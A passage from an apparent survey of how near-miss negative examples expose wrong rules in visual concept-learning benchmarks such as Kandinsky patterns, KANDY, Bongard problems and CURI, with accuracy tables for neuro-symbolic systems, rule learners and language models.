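The designers look at their own rule, imagine how someone might get it slightly wrong, and generate figures that fit the mistake. They state the wrong hypotheses in the two-pairs example, but in the three challenges they show the figures without stating the hypothesis. So if a classifier fails on an almost-true figure in a challenge, a user knows that something is wrong but has to work out the mistake from the pictures.

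It also matters whether the classifier is trained on near misses. If the training and test sets both contain labelled near misses of the same kind for h₁, a network that passes has learned to reject that kind of figure, but we can't tell whether it would have learned the rule without those examples. If the near misses appear only in the test set, the test shows what the network learned from ordinary examples. Both experiments are reasonable, and Müller and Holzinger don't say which one they have in mind.

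### Wrong rules that nobody foresaw

A set of near misses built to falsify one hypothesis may not falsify another. In the two-pairs example, every positive satisfies the hypothesis "exactly one pair of objects is identical in both shape and colour". A figure with two red circles, a blue triangle and a yellow triangle, for instance, has one identical pair, the circles.

The near misses for h₁ cannot show that this hypothesis is wrong. It correctly rejects all 810 of them, because each has either two identical pairs (when both same-shape pairs have a single colour) or none (when neither does). But it wrongly accepts a figure with two red circles, a blue triangle and a yellow square, which breaks the rule because the last two objects have different shapes. In total, it accepts 2,376 figures that break the rule, or 40% of all negatives.

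The table gives the balanced accuracy of five wrong hypotheses on all 648 positives, first with uniformly drawn negatives and then with only the near misses for h₁.

| Wrong hypothesis | Random negatives | Only near misses for h₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Two same-shape pairs (h₁) | 93.2% | 50% |
| Two same-shape pairs, at least one with a single colour | 98.6% | 90% |
| Exactly one pair identical in shape and colour | 79.9% | 100% |
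| Even number of triangles | 77.4% | 50% |
| Two triangles of different colours, two circles of the same colour (h₂) | 58.3% | 58.3% |

The identical-pair hypothesis gets a perfect score on the test that looks hardest. Replacing all the random negatives with near misses would therefore be a mistake, since random ones catch errors the dataset's makers didn't think of. It is safer to use both and report the scores separately.

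The second hypothesis in the table does well on both tests because it misclassifies only 162 negatives, the figures in which each pair has a single colour. Figures in which neither pair does are four times as common, so near misses drawn at random from the 810 will mostly be of that kind. Using equal numbers of each kind would lower this hypothesis's score from 90% to 75%.

Few designers would think of the hypothesis about triangles. Under the two-pairs rule, every positive has either no triangles or two. Every near miss for h₁ does too, so these figures expose the mistake by luck.

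A dataset maker can cover more hypotheses by changing the shape or colour of each object in a positive, one change at a time. Any positive in this example has 16 such edits, because each of the four objects can take two other colours and two other shapes. Two of the edits leave the figure positive. Of the 14 that break the rule, h₁ misclassifies the six that change a colour but not the eight that change a shape. Changing the yellow triangle to a yellow square produces the figure that the identical-pair hypothesis gets wrong. The method requires a list of the properties that the maker can change, but not a list of wrong hypotheses.

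Makers can also collect wrong rules from the people and systems they want to test. *Toward human-level concept learning* suggests using the patterns to study how a hypothesis changes as true and false figures appear in turn. A maker could record the discarded hypotheses and build near misses for each one instead of imagining wrong rules, although the next model may well produce different ones.

When figures contain few objects, a dataset can cover every combination of shapes and colours. The order of the objects makes no difference to a rule about shapes and colours, so the 6,561 assignments reduce to 495 distinct combinations. One figure for each would expose any wrong rule that depends only on shapes and colours, including rules that nobody has thought of. But the number of combinations grows quickly, to 43,758 for ten objects and about 3.1 million for twenty.

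Even a complete test of this kind checks only the labels. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) found many "reasoning shortcuts", ways to reach the right answer from wrongly identified concepts, in a later Kandinsky variant.

Size and position vary continuously, so no test can include every value. Usually the best a maker can do is choose them in the same way for positives and negatives, so that they carry no information about the label. This is impossible for the Objects and Shapes dataset as a whole, because its rule depends partly on where the objects are. The maker can still do it for the near misses by keeping a valid arrangement and changing only the colour or shape of one small object.

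## Rule-learning systems tested on Kandinsky tasks

A neural network trained on Kandinsky figures outputs only labels, so researchers must infer its criterion from its mistakes. Rule-learning systems produce a written rule that researchers can compare with the true one. Tests of these systems on Kandinsky tasks show that a wrong rule can get a high score. Occasionally a system produces the right rule but still gives wrong answers.

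### A system that already had the rules

*Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) presents the Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoner (NSFR). The system is neuro-symbolic because it recognises objects with a neural network and reasons about them with explicit logical rules. An object detector called YOLO finds each object and estimates the probability of each colour and shape. NSFR turns these estimates into facts with probabilities, such as that object 1 is red. It then applies the rules to the facts, using arithmetic versions of "and" and "or" that work on probabilities, and outputs the probability that the figure belongs to the pattern. The researchers trained the detector on 15,000 random figures and supplied the correct rules, so NSFR did not have to learn any.

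On Nine Circles, where a positive figure has three circles of each colour, NSFR labelled 95.2% of the 500 test figures correctly. ResNet-50, a standard image-classification network, memorised its 1,000 labelled training figures but learned nothing that carried over to new ones, scoring 100% in training and 50.8% on the test.

These results come from the version of Nine Circles without almost-true figures, but that matters less for these two systems than one might expect. NSFR had the right rule, so its 24 errors must come from reading the image or combining the probabilities. Misreading one circle is enough to turn a positive into a negative, and if all 24 errors were of this kind, a misreading rate of about 1.1% per circle would explain them. Almost-true figures would also have tested how accurately NSFR reads circles, since it would classify a grid with three red, four blue and two yellow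 circles as positive if it mistook one blue circle for yellow. ResNet-50 could not separate the true figures from ordinary false ones, so it had not learned a successful shortcut that near misses could expose.

Near misses matter most when a system learns its own criterion and scores well. The same study included such a system, a small network that classified figures from YOLO's output. It scored 98.1% on the "two pairs" pattern, in which two objects share a shape and a colour, and the other two share a shape but not a colour. The wrong rule "two same-shape pairs, at least one with a single colour" would score 98.6% on uniformly drawn negatives. A score of 98.1% on such negatives therefore can't show that the network had learned the right rule, and nobody can read the rule directly from the network.

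### NEUMANN learns the rule

*Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Shindo, Pfanschilling and colleagues, 2023) presented a successor called NEUMANN that finds the rules itself. It starts from a very general rule, such as "the image contains an object", and adds conditions to make more specific versions. It estimates how much each version would reduce the classification errors, samples the promising ones and refines them again. The researchers supply the possible conditions, such as "these two objects have the same shape" and "these two objects have different colours".

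NEUMANN learned rules for four Kandinsky patterns, not including Nine Circles, from 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative examples per pattern. It scored 100% on 10,000 test figures for each pattern, while an ordinary convolutional network scored between 50% and 55%.

For the two-pairs task, NEUMANN's rule requires four objects. The first and second must share both shape and colour, and the third and fourth must share a shape but differ in colour. This matches the task's definition only if the four objects are all different, which ordinary logic doesn't require. If the first and second could be the same object, they would trivially match, and the rule would require only two objects with the same shape but different colours.

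The looser reading accepts 4,554 of the 5,913 possible negatives, or 77%. NEUMANN could hardly have scored 100% on ordinary negatives with that reading, so it presumably requires the four objects to be distinct. But someone who copied the printed rule into another logic program could easily get the looser reading. Checking a learned rule therefore requires running it as the system does, not just reading it.

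### Learning from 30 images

Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, gave their system, γILP, much less help and no labels for the objects' colors or shapes. It is named after inductive logic programming (ILP), the field that studies how to learn logical rules from examples. γILP cuts each figure into its objects, and a pretrained network converts each object into a list of numbers. The system then groups similar objects into clusters and learns which clusters, or pairs of clusters, indicate a positive example.

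The raw rules therefore contain placeholders, such as "some relation holds between an object from cluster V and one from cluster R". To put a placeholder into words, Gao and colleagues show a language model pictures from the clusters and ask it what the pictures have in common or how they are related.

The experiments covered three patterns, with 30 training and 30 test figures for each, half of them positive. "One red" requires at least one red object, and "one triangle" requires at least one triangle. The experiments also included other classifiers and several language models, which received the same examples. The table shows some of the accuracies.

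| System | Two pairs | One red | One triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| γILP with a vision transformer as encoder | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| γILP with a different encoder | 64% | 77% | 77% |
| RIPPER, an older rule learner, on clustered objects | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformer alone | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| ResNet | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 38% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 100% | 100% |
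| o3 | 50% | 63% | 37% |

Gao and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and reported the highest accuracy. Someone who labelled the 30 figures by tossing a coin, and kept the best of ten attempts, would score about 64% on average, rather than 50%. Most of the scores in the two-pairs column are therefore hard to distinguish from guessing. The 75% is probably better than luck, since the best of ten coin-tossing attempts would get 23 or more figures right only about 3% of the time. The language models all date from 2025 and are much older than the GPT-6.1 Terra that Ogata and colleagues tested, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

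Manhaeve, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, write that the variety of systems and benchmarks makes fair comparison difficult. The scores on the "two pairs" task illustrate this. NSFR scored 100% when given the correct rule, NEUMANN scored 100% with 20,000 training figures and a ready-made condition for "same shape", and γILP scored 75% with 30 training figures and neither the rule nor the condition supplied.

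### A learned rule for two pairs

γILP's rule for two pairs, once Gao and colleagues had put it into words, was that some two objects share a shape but differ in colour. This is the loose reading of NEUMANN's rule. It leaves out the second pair entirely, as Gao and colleagues point out.

Every positive contains a same-shape pair in two colours, so the rule accepts all the positives and has a recall of 1. Its precision, the share of accepted figures that are positive, is below 1 because the rule also accepts negatives with such a pair. One of these negatives has a red circle and a blue circle beside a yellow triangle and a yellow square. Another has a red and a blue circle beside a red and a blue triangle, so neither pair has a single colour.

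A precision below 1 means that at least one negative in Gao and colleagues' data satisfied the rule. They don't state how they made the negatives, but almost any method would have produced some that satisfy it. The rule's balanced accuracy is 61.5% with uniformly drawn negatives and 60% with only the near misses for h₁, the hypothesis that two same-shape pairs are enough. Near misses add almost nothing here because the rule is so broad that ordinary negatives refute it about as well.

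The wording also made the rule broader. γILP had found separate clusters for triangles and circles, and the language model described their relations as "same shape (triangle) with different colors" and "same shape (circle) with different colors". Gao and colleagues then merged these descriptions into one statement about any shape. The 75% accuracy is the trained system's, and the merged statement could be more or less accurate.

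γILP learned both over-general and over-specific rules for the same pattern. Gao and colleagues report one rule that had a precision of 1 but a recall below 1 because it covered only one combination of shapes and colours.

RIPPER scored 70%, close to γILP's score, with rules such as "no object from cluster 8, 6 or 0". Gao and colleagues looked at the pictures in those clusters and found no concept that explained the pattern, so a reader cannot compare the rule with the pattern's definition.

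### Rules stated by language models

Gao and colleagues also asked the language models for their rules. On the one red task, GPT-5 correctly answered that a figure is positive if it contains any red shape, yet it labelled only 38% of the test figures correctly, which is worse than guessing. GPT-5 evidently knew the rule but could not reliably apply it to the images, a problem that a test would miss if it asked for only the rule or only the labels.

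For two pairs, GPT-5's rule was that the number of triangles is even, which is one of the wrong hypotheses in the earlier table of balanced accuracies. Gao and colleagues say the rule has low recall, but as worded it accepts every positive example, so its recall can't be low. They may have calculated recall from the labels GPT-5 gave rather than from the rule itself.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer, with the rule that every shape present appears an even number of times and the figure has at least two colours. This rule also accepts every positive, but it wrongly accepts 990 of the 5,913 possible negatives. With uniformly drawn negatives it would have a balanced accuracy of 91.6%, whereas Gemini scored 46%.

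One plausible explanation is that Gemini didn't use its own rule when it labelled the figures, as seems to have happened with GPT-5 on one red. Another is that most of the negatives were near misses with two same-shape pairs, in which case Gemini's rule would score only about 53%. The second explanation fits Gao and colleagues' remark that the rule's precision was very low, since its precision would be 86% on a balanced test with uniform negatives. It also fits Gemini's perfect scores on the two easier patterns, which suggest that it could see the shapes and colours well enough. But the paper doesn't describe how the negatives were drawn, so a reader can't tell whether the rule was bad or Gemini misapplied a good one.

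The model o3 produced the rule that all the shapes in a positive figure have the same colour. No two-pairs figure satisfies this rule, so it rejects every positive. Following it would also mean rejecting nearly every negative and scoring about 50%, which is what o3 scored.

### How KANDY generates its images

Gao and colleagues had to judge each stated rule by hand. KANDY makes this easier because each of its tasks comes with a true rule that a computer can run. In *The KANDY Benchmark*, Lorello, Lippi and Melacci (2024) released the KANDY generator with a set of 20 easy tasks and a set of 18 hard ones. The journal *Machine Learning* published the paper in 2025.

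A person who designs a KANDY task writes one recipe for positives, another for negatives and usually a true rule in the logic language Prolog. The generator then repeats these steps:

1. It picks one of the two recipes with equal probability and makes the random choices that the recipe leaves open, such as a shape's colour.
2. The result is a symbolic tree. The leaves are single shapes, such as a small red triangle, and each branching point is an arrangement, such as a stack, a row or a grid.
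3. It discards the tree if the task already has an identical one.
4. It runs the true rule on the tree. It discards a tree from the positive recipe that breaks the rule, and a tree from the negative recipe that satisfies it.
5. It draws the surviving trees with slight random changes to size and colour.

The fourth step is the same check that near misses for h₁ need. With it, the designer can write a loose procedure for generating the negatives and use the rule to remove the mistakes. Lorello and colleagues use this method often, but warn that it can leave a task with more images of one label than the other.

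One easy task shows how the method produces near misses. Its rule is "a triangle and a square of the same colour", and its negatives are generated in three ways. The first draws a triangle and a square in any colours and removes the pairs that satisfy the rule, which leaves near misses for "a triangle and a square". The second draws two objects of the same colour with any shapes, which gives near misses for "two objects of the same colour". The third draws any two objects, which gives random negatives.

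Lorello and colleagues describe the negatives in the easy set as perceptually similar to the positives. This is less true of the first nine tasks, where each image contains one object and the object in a negative lacks the required shape or colour.

### Right answers and wrong rules

Lorello and colleagues tested several neural networks on the images. The best average accuracy was 74% on the easy tasks and 59% on the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. The networks trained on only 50 images per easy task and 80 per hard task. With 800 images per hard task, the best result rose to 70%.

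The researchers also tested Aleph, a long-established inductive logic programming (ILP) system. Aleph received the symbolic trees instead of the images, as if a perfect vision system had already recognised everything. Its average accuracy on the easy tasks was between 88% and 96%, depending on how the researchers wrote the trees and how many conditions they allowed in the rules. The networks also had to learn to interpret the images, so this result doesn't show that Aleph learns better than they do.

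Popper, the program that Cropper and Morel built around over-general and over-specific hypotheses, ran out of time on most tasks. When it finished, it scored below 50% even on the training data.

According to Lorello and colleagues, Aleph found the correct rule for only 13 of the 20 easy tasks in every setting. A correct rule applied to perfect symbols should make no mistakes, so we can estimate how well the wrong rules did. If the average over all 20 tasks is 96% and 13 of them score 100%, the other seven must average about 89%. The table shows the same estimate for each setting. "Small" and "large" refer to vocabularies of 17 and 39 conditions.

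| Aleph's setting | Easy: accuracy | Easy: correct rules | Easy: wrong rules' average | Hard: accuracy | Hard: correct rules | Hard: wrong rules' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested trees, small vocabulary | 91% | 13 of 20 | 74% | 65% | 5 of 18 | 52% |
| Nested trees, large vocabulary | 96% | 13 of 20 | 89% | 66% | 6 of 18 | 49% |
| Trees split into linked parts, small vocabulary | 88% | 13 of 20 | 66% | 64% | 3 of 18 | 57% |
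| Trees split into linked parts, large vocabulary | 91% | 13 of 20 | 74% | 57% | 3 of 18 | 48% |

The problem is clearest in the first two rows, where going from the small to the large vocabulary raised average accuracy on the easy tasks from 91% to 96% but left the number of correct rules at 13. Aleph's wrong rules simply labeled more examples correctly. Someone who saw only the accuracy would probably conclude that Aleph had found the correct rule for more tasks.

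On the hard tasks, the wrong rules did little better than guessing, so accuracy was a fairer measure of the rules. Many of Aleph's rules for these tasks were too specific, and some included clauses that accept exactly one training image, which amounts to memorising it.

The test sets were also small, with 25 images per easy task and 10 per hard task. A rule that mislabels one image in ten has a 35% chance of a perfect score on 10 images, and a 7% chance on 25.

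Lorello and colleagues also gave Aleph a still larger vocabulary that contained the answers, including a ready-made condition for "is a house". Aleph did worse, because there were too many combinations to search in the time allowed. So a learner can produce a wrong rule even when the examples are adequate, because its search didn't reach the right one.

### Three of Aleph's wrong rules

In one easy task, the rightmost object in a row must be a red triangle and at least one object in the row must be blue. There are four kinds of negative example. In the first, the row has a blue object and a red triangle, but the triangle is not at the right end. The second has a blue object but no red triangle at the right end, the third has the triangle at the right end but no blue object, and the fourth has neither.

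With the small vocabulary, Aleph learned the rule that the row contains something red and something blue. This rule accepts every positive, but also every negative from the first part of the recipe, which are near misses designed to expose this kind of mistake. Its precision was 0.75, so a quarter of the images it accepted were negatives.

Near misses can refute a hypothesis, but they could not have led Aleph to the right rule, because the small vocabulary lacks the condition needed to express it, one for the last object in a row.

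One hard task lacked such near misses. Its images show four groups of objects along a diagonal, and the rule is that at least one group is a "tower", a vertical stack of two or three squares of the same size. Aleph learned that at least one group is a stack of squares but left out the size requirement. An image containing a small square stacked with a large one, but no tower, would expose this error.

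The generator makes each negative for this task by drawing four random groups. If it chooses evenly among the possible shapes, sizes and arrangements, only about 3% to 6% of the negatives contain a stack of squares in mixed sizes. The 80 training images would include one or two of these, and the 10 test images would usually include none. Lorello and colleagues also allowed each Aleph rule to accept up to five negatives, so that Aleph could still learn from data with errors. Aleph could therefore keep a rule that wrongly accepted one or two near misses. Even on a very large test set, that rule would have a balanced accuracy of 97% or more.

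The designers could fix this by adding a line to the recipe that generates stacks of squares of any sizes, then using the true rule to discard the real towers. They would also need more of these images than the number of errors the learner tolerates.

In another hard task, the rule is that the objects all share a colour if their number is odd and all share a shape if it is even. The negatives swap the two conditions, so odd-numbered sets share a shape and even-numbered sets share a colour. These near misses rule out "all the objects share a colour or a shape", so the learner has to count the objects.

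Aleph produced six clauses, and an image had to satisfy only one of them. One clause accepts images with an odd number of objects, including a square and a circle. Another accepts images with an even number of objects, including a red one and a yellow one. Both clauses misdescribe the rule. For example, a red square, a blue circle and a yellow triangle satisfy the first clause but don't share a colour. However, no negative in the dataset satisfies either clause, because negatives with an odd number of objects have only one shape and those with an even number have only one colour.

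Lorello and colleagues list this result as a failure, and some of the other clauses are plainly arbitrary. One accepts any horizontal row with an odd number of objects and a small one in the middle. But a learner could have found a neater rule, "mixed shapes if the number is odd, mixed colours if it is even". This rule accepts no negatives and rejects only the few positives whose objects match in both shape and colour, so it would score almost perfectly without checking whether anything matches. Random negatives with mixed shapes and mixed colours would refute it, but the recipe contains none.

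### Making near misses from the learned rule

The tower task needed more near misses and the odd-and-even task needed random negatives. In both cases, the designers chose the negatives before they knew what Aleph would learn. Because KANDY's true rules and Aleph's learned rules are both Prolog programs, a researcher could also find examples after Aleph has learned a rule. They could generate random trees from a broad recipe, run both rules on each tree and keep those on which the rules disagree. These trees are counterfactual figures in Müller and Holzinger's sense. For the tower task they would be diagonals with a mixed-size stack, and for the odd-and-even task they would include odd rows with several shapes and several colours.

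If the search finds no disagreement, the two rules are equivalent on everything the recipe is likely to produce. The search gives stronger evidence of equivalence than a perfect score on 10 test images, and it is more reliable than comparing the rules' wording. Any image on which the rules disagree can go into the next version of the dataset as a labelled near miss.

The method needs a learned rule that a computer can run. If a language model produces the rule as a sentence, someone must first translate it into a program and decide what it means, for example whether "even" includes zero. An ordinary neural network has no rule to run, but a researcher can still draw the trees as images and compare the network's labels with the true ones.

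## Bongard problems and CURI: negatives chosen against rival rules

Some of KANDY's recipes left out the one kind of image that would have shown that a learned rule was wrong. Mikhail Bongard, a Russian computer scientist, tried to avoid such gaps by choosing every image himself. His 1970 book *Pattern Recognition* contains 100 visual puzzles, now known as Bongard problems. Each has six black-and-white drawings on the left that obey a rule and six on the right that don't, and the solver has to state the rule. In problem 3, the figures on the left are outlines and those on the right are solid.

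### Twelve images chosen by hand

Bongard picked the twelve images in each problem to convey a rule he had in mind. In *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018) argue that the solver therefore has to work out what he meant, which differs from generalising from random samples.

Their best example is problem 21, where every image on the left contains a small figure and no image on the right does. In one of the left-hand images, all the figures are small. Without that image, a solver might think that a large figure must be present too, or that the rule is variation in size. The image has to be a positive because the rule "a small figure and a large figure" is narrower than the true rule, so it correctly excludes every negative and no negative can refute it.

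Random sampling would often miss the image in which every figure is small. Suppose each image has four figures, and each figure is equally likely to be small or large. Of the 15 size patterns that include a small figure, only one is all small, so six randomly drawn positives would omit it about 66% of the time.

Depeweg and colleagues wrote a program that extracts shapes and their properties from the images, builds candidate rules in a formal language and estimates each rule's probability. When the program took into account that Bongard had chosen the images deliberately, the rules it rated most probable agreed well with his solutions. It still fell far short of solving all 100 problems. Phaeaco, an earlier program that also worked from the images, could reliably solve only about ten.

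The right-hand images usually follow a rule of their own. In problem 25, the left side has black triangles and the right side has black circles. This makes the contrast easy to see, but it also lets "no black circle" separate the sides as well as "a black triangle" does.

### Editing a drawing, a photograph or a caption

A hundred problems are too few to train a neural network, so Nie, Yu and colleagues (2020) generated 12,000 for *BONGARD-LOGO* by writing short drawing programs in the LOGO language. Each command draws a line or an arc and sets its length, angle and type of stroke, such as plain, zigzag or a chain of small circles.

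In 3,600 of the problems, the rule is a particular sequence of strokes. The generator makes similar-looking negatives by randomly changing one command, for instance from a straight line to a zigzag. In the other problems, the rule is a shape or a property such as "convex", and the type of stroke doesn't matter, so a trapezoid drawn in zigzags is still a trapezoid. The same edit therefore produces a near miss under one rule and a positive under another. Similarly, an equilateral triangle can be an example of "equilateral triangle" or of "convex", and solvers need the other images to tell which rule is intended.

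Bongard-HOI, released in 2022, applies the idea to photographs of people using objects. Its negatives keep the object and change the action. If the positives show people riding bicycles, the negatives might show people pushing or repairing them, so recognising a bicycle is not enough to tell the two sets apart. But the designers depend on the photographs available. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) required at least 100 different examples for each Bongard-HOI problem, which left 67 of the 166 problems.

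*Bongard-OpenWorld* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) started from written concepts such as "animals are running". For the positives, ChatGPT expanded each concept into ten descriptions with distracting extra content, and for the negatives, it edited the concept into ten descriptions that only partly overlapped with it. Annotators then chose among the descriptions and searched the web for matching photographs. A negative might show animals asleep, which a model that had noticed only the animals would wrongly accept.

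For the test images, Wu and colleagues used CLIP, a network that compares images, to pick the positive least like the other positives, and they chose the negative in a similar way. An unusual positive is a good test for over-specific hypotheses. However, no program can check whether a photograph obeys the rule, so people made the final check. The photographs also differ in many ways besides the intended one, and it's not possible to tell from a mistake on one of them which part of the concept a model missed.

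Solvers of these three datasets label new images without having to state the rule. On Bongard-OpenWorld, people were right 91% of the time and the best model was right 64% of the time; guessing would be right 50% of the time. Nie and colleagues also found that every model they tested did much worse than people. These results predate 2025 and are now mostly of historical interest.

### How CURI finds rival rules

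In all three datasets, the designers decided in advance what kind of change would make a good negative. *CURI* (Compositional Reasoning Under Uncertainty; Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) used a program to search for rival rules and choose negatives that refute them.

Each scene contains two to five cubes, spheres or cylinders, which vary in colour, size, material and position. Vedantam and colleagues generated two million rules from a formal grammar and filtered them down to 14,929. A program then builds each set of examples as follows:

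1. It picks a true rule from the list, favouring short ones.
2. It picks five random scenes that satisfy the rule.
3. It finds other rules in the list that all five scenes also satisfy.
4. It picks 20 scenes that satisfy one of these rivals but break the true rule. If no such scenes exist, it uses random ones.
5. If a random scene turns out to satisfy the true rule, it relabels that scene as a positive.

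The program repeats steps 2 to 5 to make a second set of scenes, which the learner has to classify. For easy negatives, it skips the search for rivals and picks 20 random scenes.

Vedantam and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a scene of two blue spheres that counts as "daxy". The word could mean "only blue spheres", "only spheres" or "only two objects". If the true rule is "only blue spheres", a negative example with two red spheres rules out "only spheres", and one with two blue cubes rules out "only two objects".

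Real CURI rules can be much stranger. One requires at least one object to have a row number higher than its column number, and all the other objects to be in row 5. The five positives also satisfied the rule "every object is brown or has a row number higher than its column number". The program used this and similar rivals to pick the negatives, after which only the true rule in the list still fits. This takes 25 examples, whereas the Gavagai Benchmark uses one positive and a few chosen negatives.

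Each hard negative lies in H \ R, where H is the set of scenes that a rival rule accepts and R is the set that the true rule accepts. If the rival is stricter than the true rule, H \ R is empty and the search finds no hard negatives. Only positives can eliminate such a rival, but the program draws them at random, so they may not include one that does, like Bongard's all-small image.

The list of rival rules also has gaps, because Vedantam and colleagues removed every rule true of more than 10% of scenes to avoid trivial ones. If the eight colours are equally common, "contains a blue object" is true of about 23% of two-object scenes and 49% of five-object scenes, so it can't be a rival. A negative chosen to refute "all objects are blue" would also refute "contains a blue object", but the program uses "all objects are blue" as a rival only when every object in the positives happens to be blue.

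### Accuracy with hard and easy negatives

Vedantam and colleagues trained several networks to classify new scenes after seeing the labelled examples. Each network averages its internal representations of the positives and negatives separately, then gives a new scene the label of the nearer average. The table shows the balanced accuracy of one network, a relation network, which compares parts of the image in pairs. Each row shows a different way the test rules depart from the training rules.

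| What is new in the test rules | Easy negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (only the examples are new) | 92.1% | 87.5% |
| Randomly chosen new rules | 93.5% | 87.6% |
| Combinations of a property and a number | 90.0% | 77.7% |
| Combinations of colour and material | 90.3% | 84.7% |
| Combinations of colour and position | 92.9% | 90.9% |
| Combinations of colour with "and" or "or" | 89.4% | 84.5% |
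| Longer rules | 87.8% | 84.5% |
| Colours that no training rule mentioned | 80.9% | 75.6% |
| A shape that no training rule mentioned | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Average | 88.8% | 83.4% |

Accuracy is lower with hard negatives in every row, by 5.4 points on average and by 12.3 points for rules about numbers. But each column reports results for a separate network, trained and tested on the same kind of negative. The table doesn't include networks trained on easy negatives and tested on hard ones, for which the drop would probably be larger.

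Hard negatives make the test scenes more difficult, but as labelled examples they give more information about the rule. A second score comes closer to isolating the benefit of that information. It measures how well a network ranks positives above negatives among 44,787 scenes, which were apparently the same for both kinds of negative. An ideal learner should score higher after seeing hard negatives, but on randomly chosen new rules the relation network scored 58.5% with hard negatives and 65.8% with random ones. Averaging may be the cause, because near misses resemble the positives and so bring the average of the negatives closer to that of the positives. Another possibility is that few of the scenes are near misses, which would favour a network trained on random negatives.

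Vedantam and colleagues compared the networks with ideal learners rather than with people. One of these reasons perfectly but considers only the rules used in training. On rules about numbers, the best networks beat this learner when the negatives were easy and lost to it when they were hard. Someone who had tested only easy negatives could have concluded that the networks generalised beyond their training rules.

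### Choosing a rule and stating a rule

These networks date from 2020 and do not output a rule. In *RuleForge*, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) asked more recent vision-language models to state the rule. Their dataset, Bongard-Forge100k, contains 108,797 computer-drawn problems with six positives and six negatives each. When a rule has two conditions, close negatives satisfy one and break the other, so neither condition alone separates the positives from the negatives.

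A model receives the twelve images, chooses a rule from a short list, and also writes the rule in free text. Xu and colleagues trained some small models on 86,000 of the problems, while GPT-6-Sol and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had no such training. The "new combinations" in the table are pairs of conditions that never occurred together in the training problems.

| Model | Familiar rules: chose correctly | Stated correctly | Both | New combinations: chose correctly | Stated correctly | Both |
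|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 68.8% | 21.3% | 16.2% | 84.1% | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 31.0% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 37.6% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 87.3% | 38.3% | 35.4% | 58.7% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| UniLIP-3B, trained | 85.0% | 24.6% | 21.8% | 66.0% | 16.5% | 7.0% |

On the new combinations, GPT-6-Sol chose the right rule from a list 84% of the time but stated it without one only 5% of the time. Checking each listed rule against the images is much easier than finding the rule. GPT-6-Sol also seems to understand the rules once it has them. When Xu and colleagues gave it a rule and asked for a program to draw new positives and negatives, 83% of the scenes for the new combinations were correct.

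UniLIP is inconsistent in the opposite way. When it stated the right rule for a new combination, it chose a wrong rule from the list more than half the time. So stating the right rule is poor evidence that a model will choose it from a list, and vice versa.

In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) tested models on the last 99 of Bongard's original 100 problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44 and GPT-4o solved 24. For comparison, they quote results from Wüst and colleagues (2025), in which people solved 47 on average, the five best people averaged 63, and OpenAI's o1 solved 43. All three models are well behind the best current models.

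Langenfeld and colleagues also built a system that raised the number of problems solved to 51 for Claude and 31 for GPT-4o. The model proposes twelve rules for each problem and tries to turn each one into a Python program that classifies the images. An optimiser adjusts any numerical thresholds, such as how long a shape must be to count as "elongated". If no program works well enough, the model classifies the images directly. The system then selects the rule that performs best on held-out images.

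Bongard's problems and their solutions have been public for decades, so the models may have memorised some. To check, Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the positives and negatives in a separate classification test, and Claude's accuracy barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%. But the models were given the true rule in this test, so it is weak evidence about whether they remembered the rules when they had to find them. Claude misclassified about one image in six even when given the rule.

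Neither study shows whether a model that labels new images correctly without being given the rule can also state it. The closest evidence is a reverse case from Gao and colleagues' small test, in which GPT-5 stated the right rule on "one red" but mislabelled most of the figures. Langenfeld and colleagues point out that a model may state one rule but use something else to classify. A rule written as a program avoids this problem because the program itself produces the labels.

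### Several rules for the same twelve images

One objection to grading stated rules is that more than one rule may separate the same twelve images. This can easily happen by chance. If a solver ranks the images by an irrelevant measurement, there are 924 ways to choose which six come first, and two of them put all six images from one side first. A computer can try thousands of irrelevant measurements, and about one in 462 will look like a solution.

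In problem 71, the left-hand images have a figure inside a figure that is inside another. Depeweg and colleagues trained a decision tree, a standard classifier that applies a series of cut-offs, on measurements such as area and perimeter. It separated all twelve images using small accidental differences in perimeter. The usual safeguard is to hold back some images and predict their labels, but this is unreliable here because the held-back image may be the one that makes the rule clear, as in problem 21.

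Dataset makers can remove some of these accidental rules. Xu and colleagues' generator rejects a problem if the number of objects or the frequency of a single attribute perfectly separates the two sides, but it checks only a fixed list of properties. Close negatives also help, because an image that differs from a positive in one relevant respect usually matches it in most irrelevant ones.

Some ambiguity remains, and graders deal with it differently. Langenfeld and colleagues accept any rule that properly separates the two sides, even if Bongard had another in mind. For problem 25, both of their human raters accepted GPT-4o's rule that no filled black circle is present. That rule and "a black triangle" would give different answers for a new image with a black square, but none of Bongard's twelve images has one.

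The raters often had to make difficult judgements. They disagreed on 10 of the 100 rules from the system with Claude, and these 10 counted as wrong because a rule needed both votes. If one vote had been enough, the score would have risen from 52 to 62, counting the first problem. For problem 75, where the triangle is on the concave side of an arc, one rater accepted a rule that described the opposite arrangement.

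The raters' standards also varied between lists. For problem 13, both accepted Claude's "a vertical rectangle or a horizontal ellipse", but one rejected GPT-4o's nearly identical "vertically aligned rectangle or horizontally aligned ellipse". With this much variation, Claude's lead of 51 to 47 over the average person is too small to mean much.

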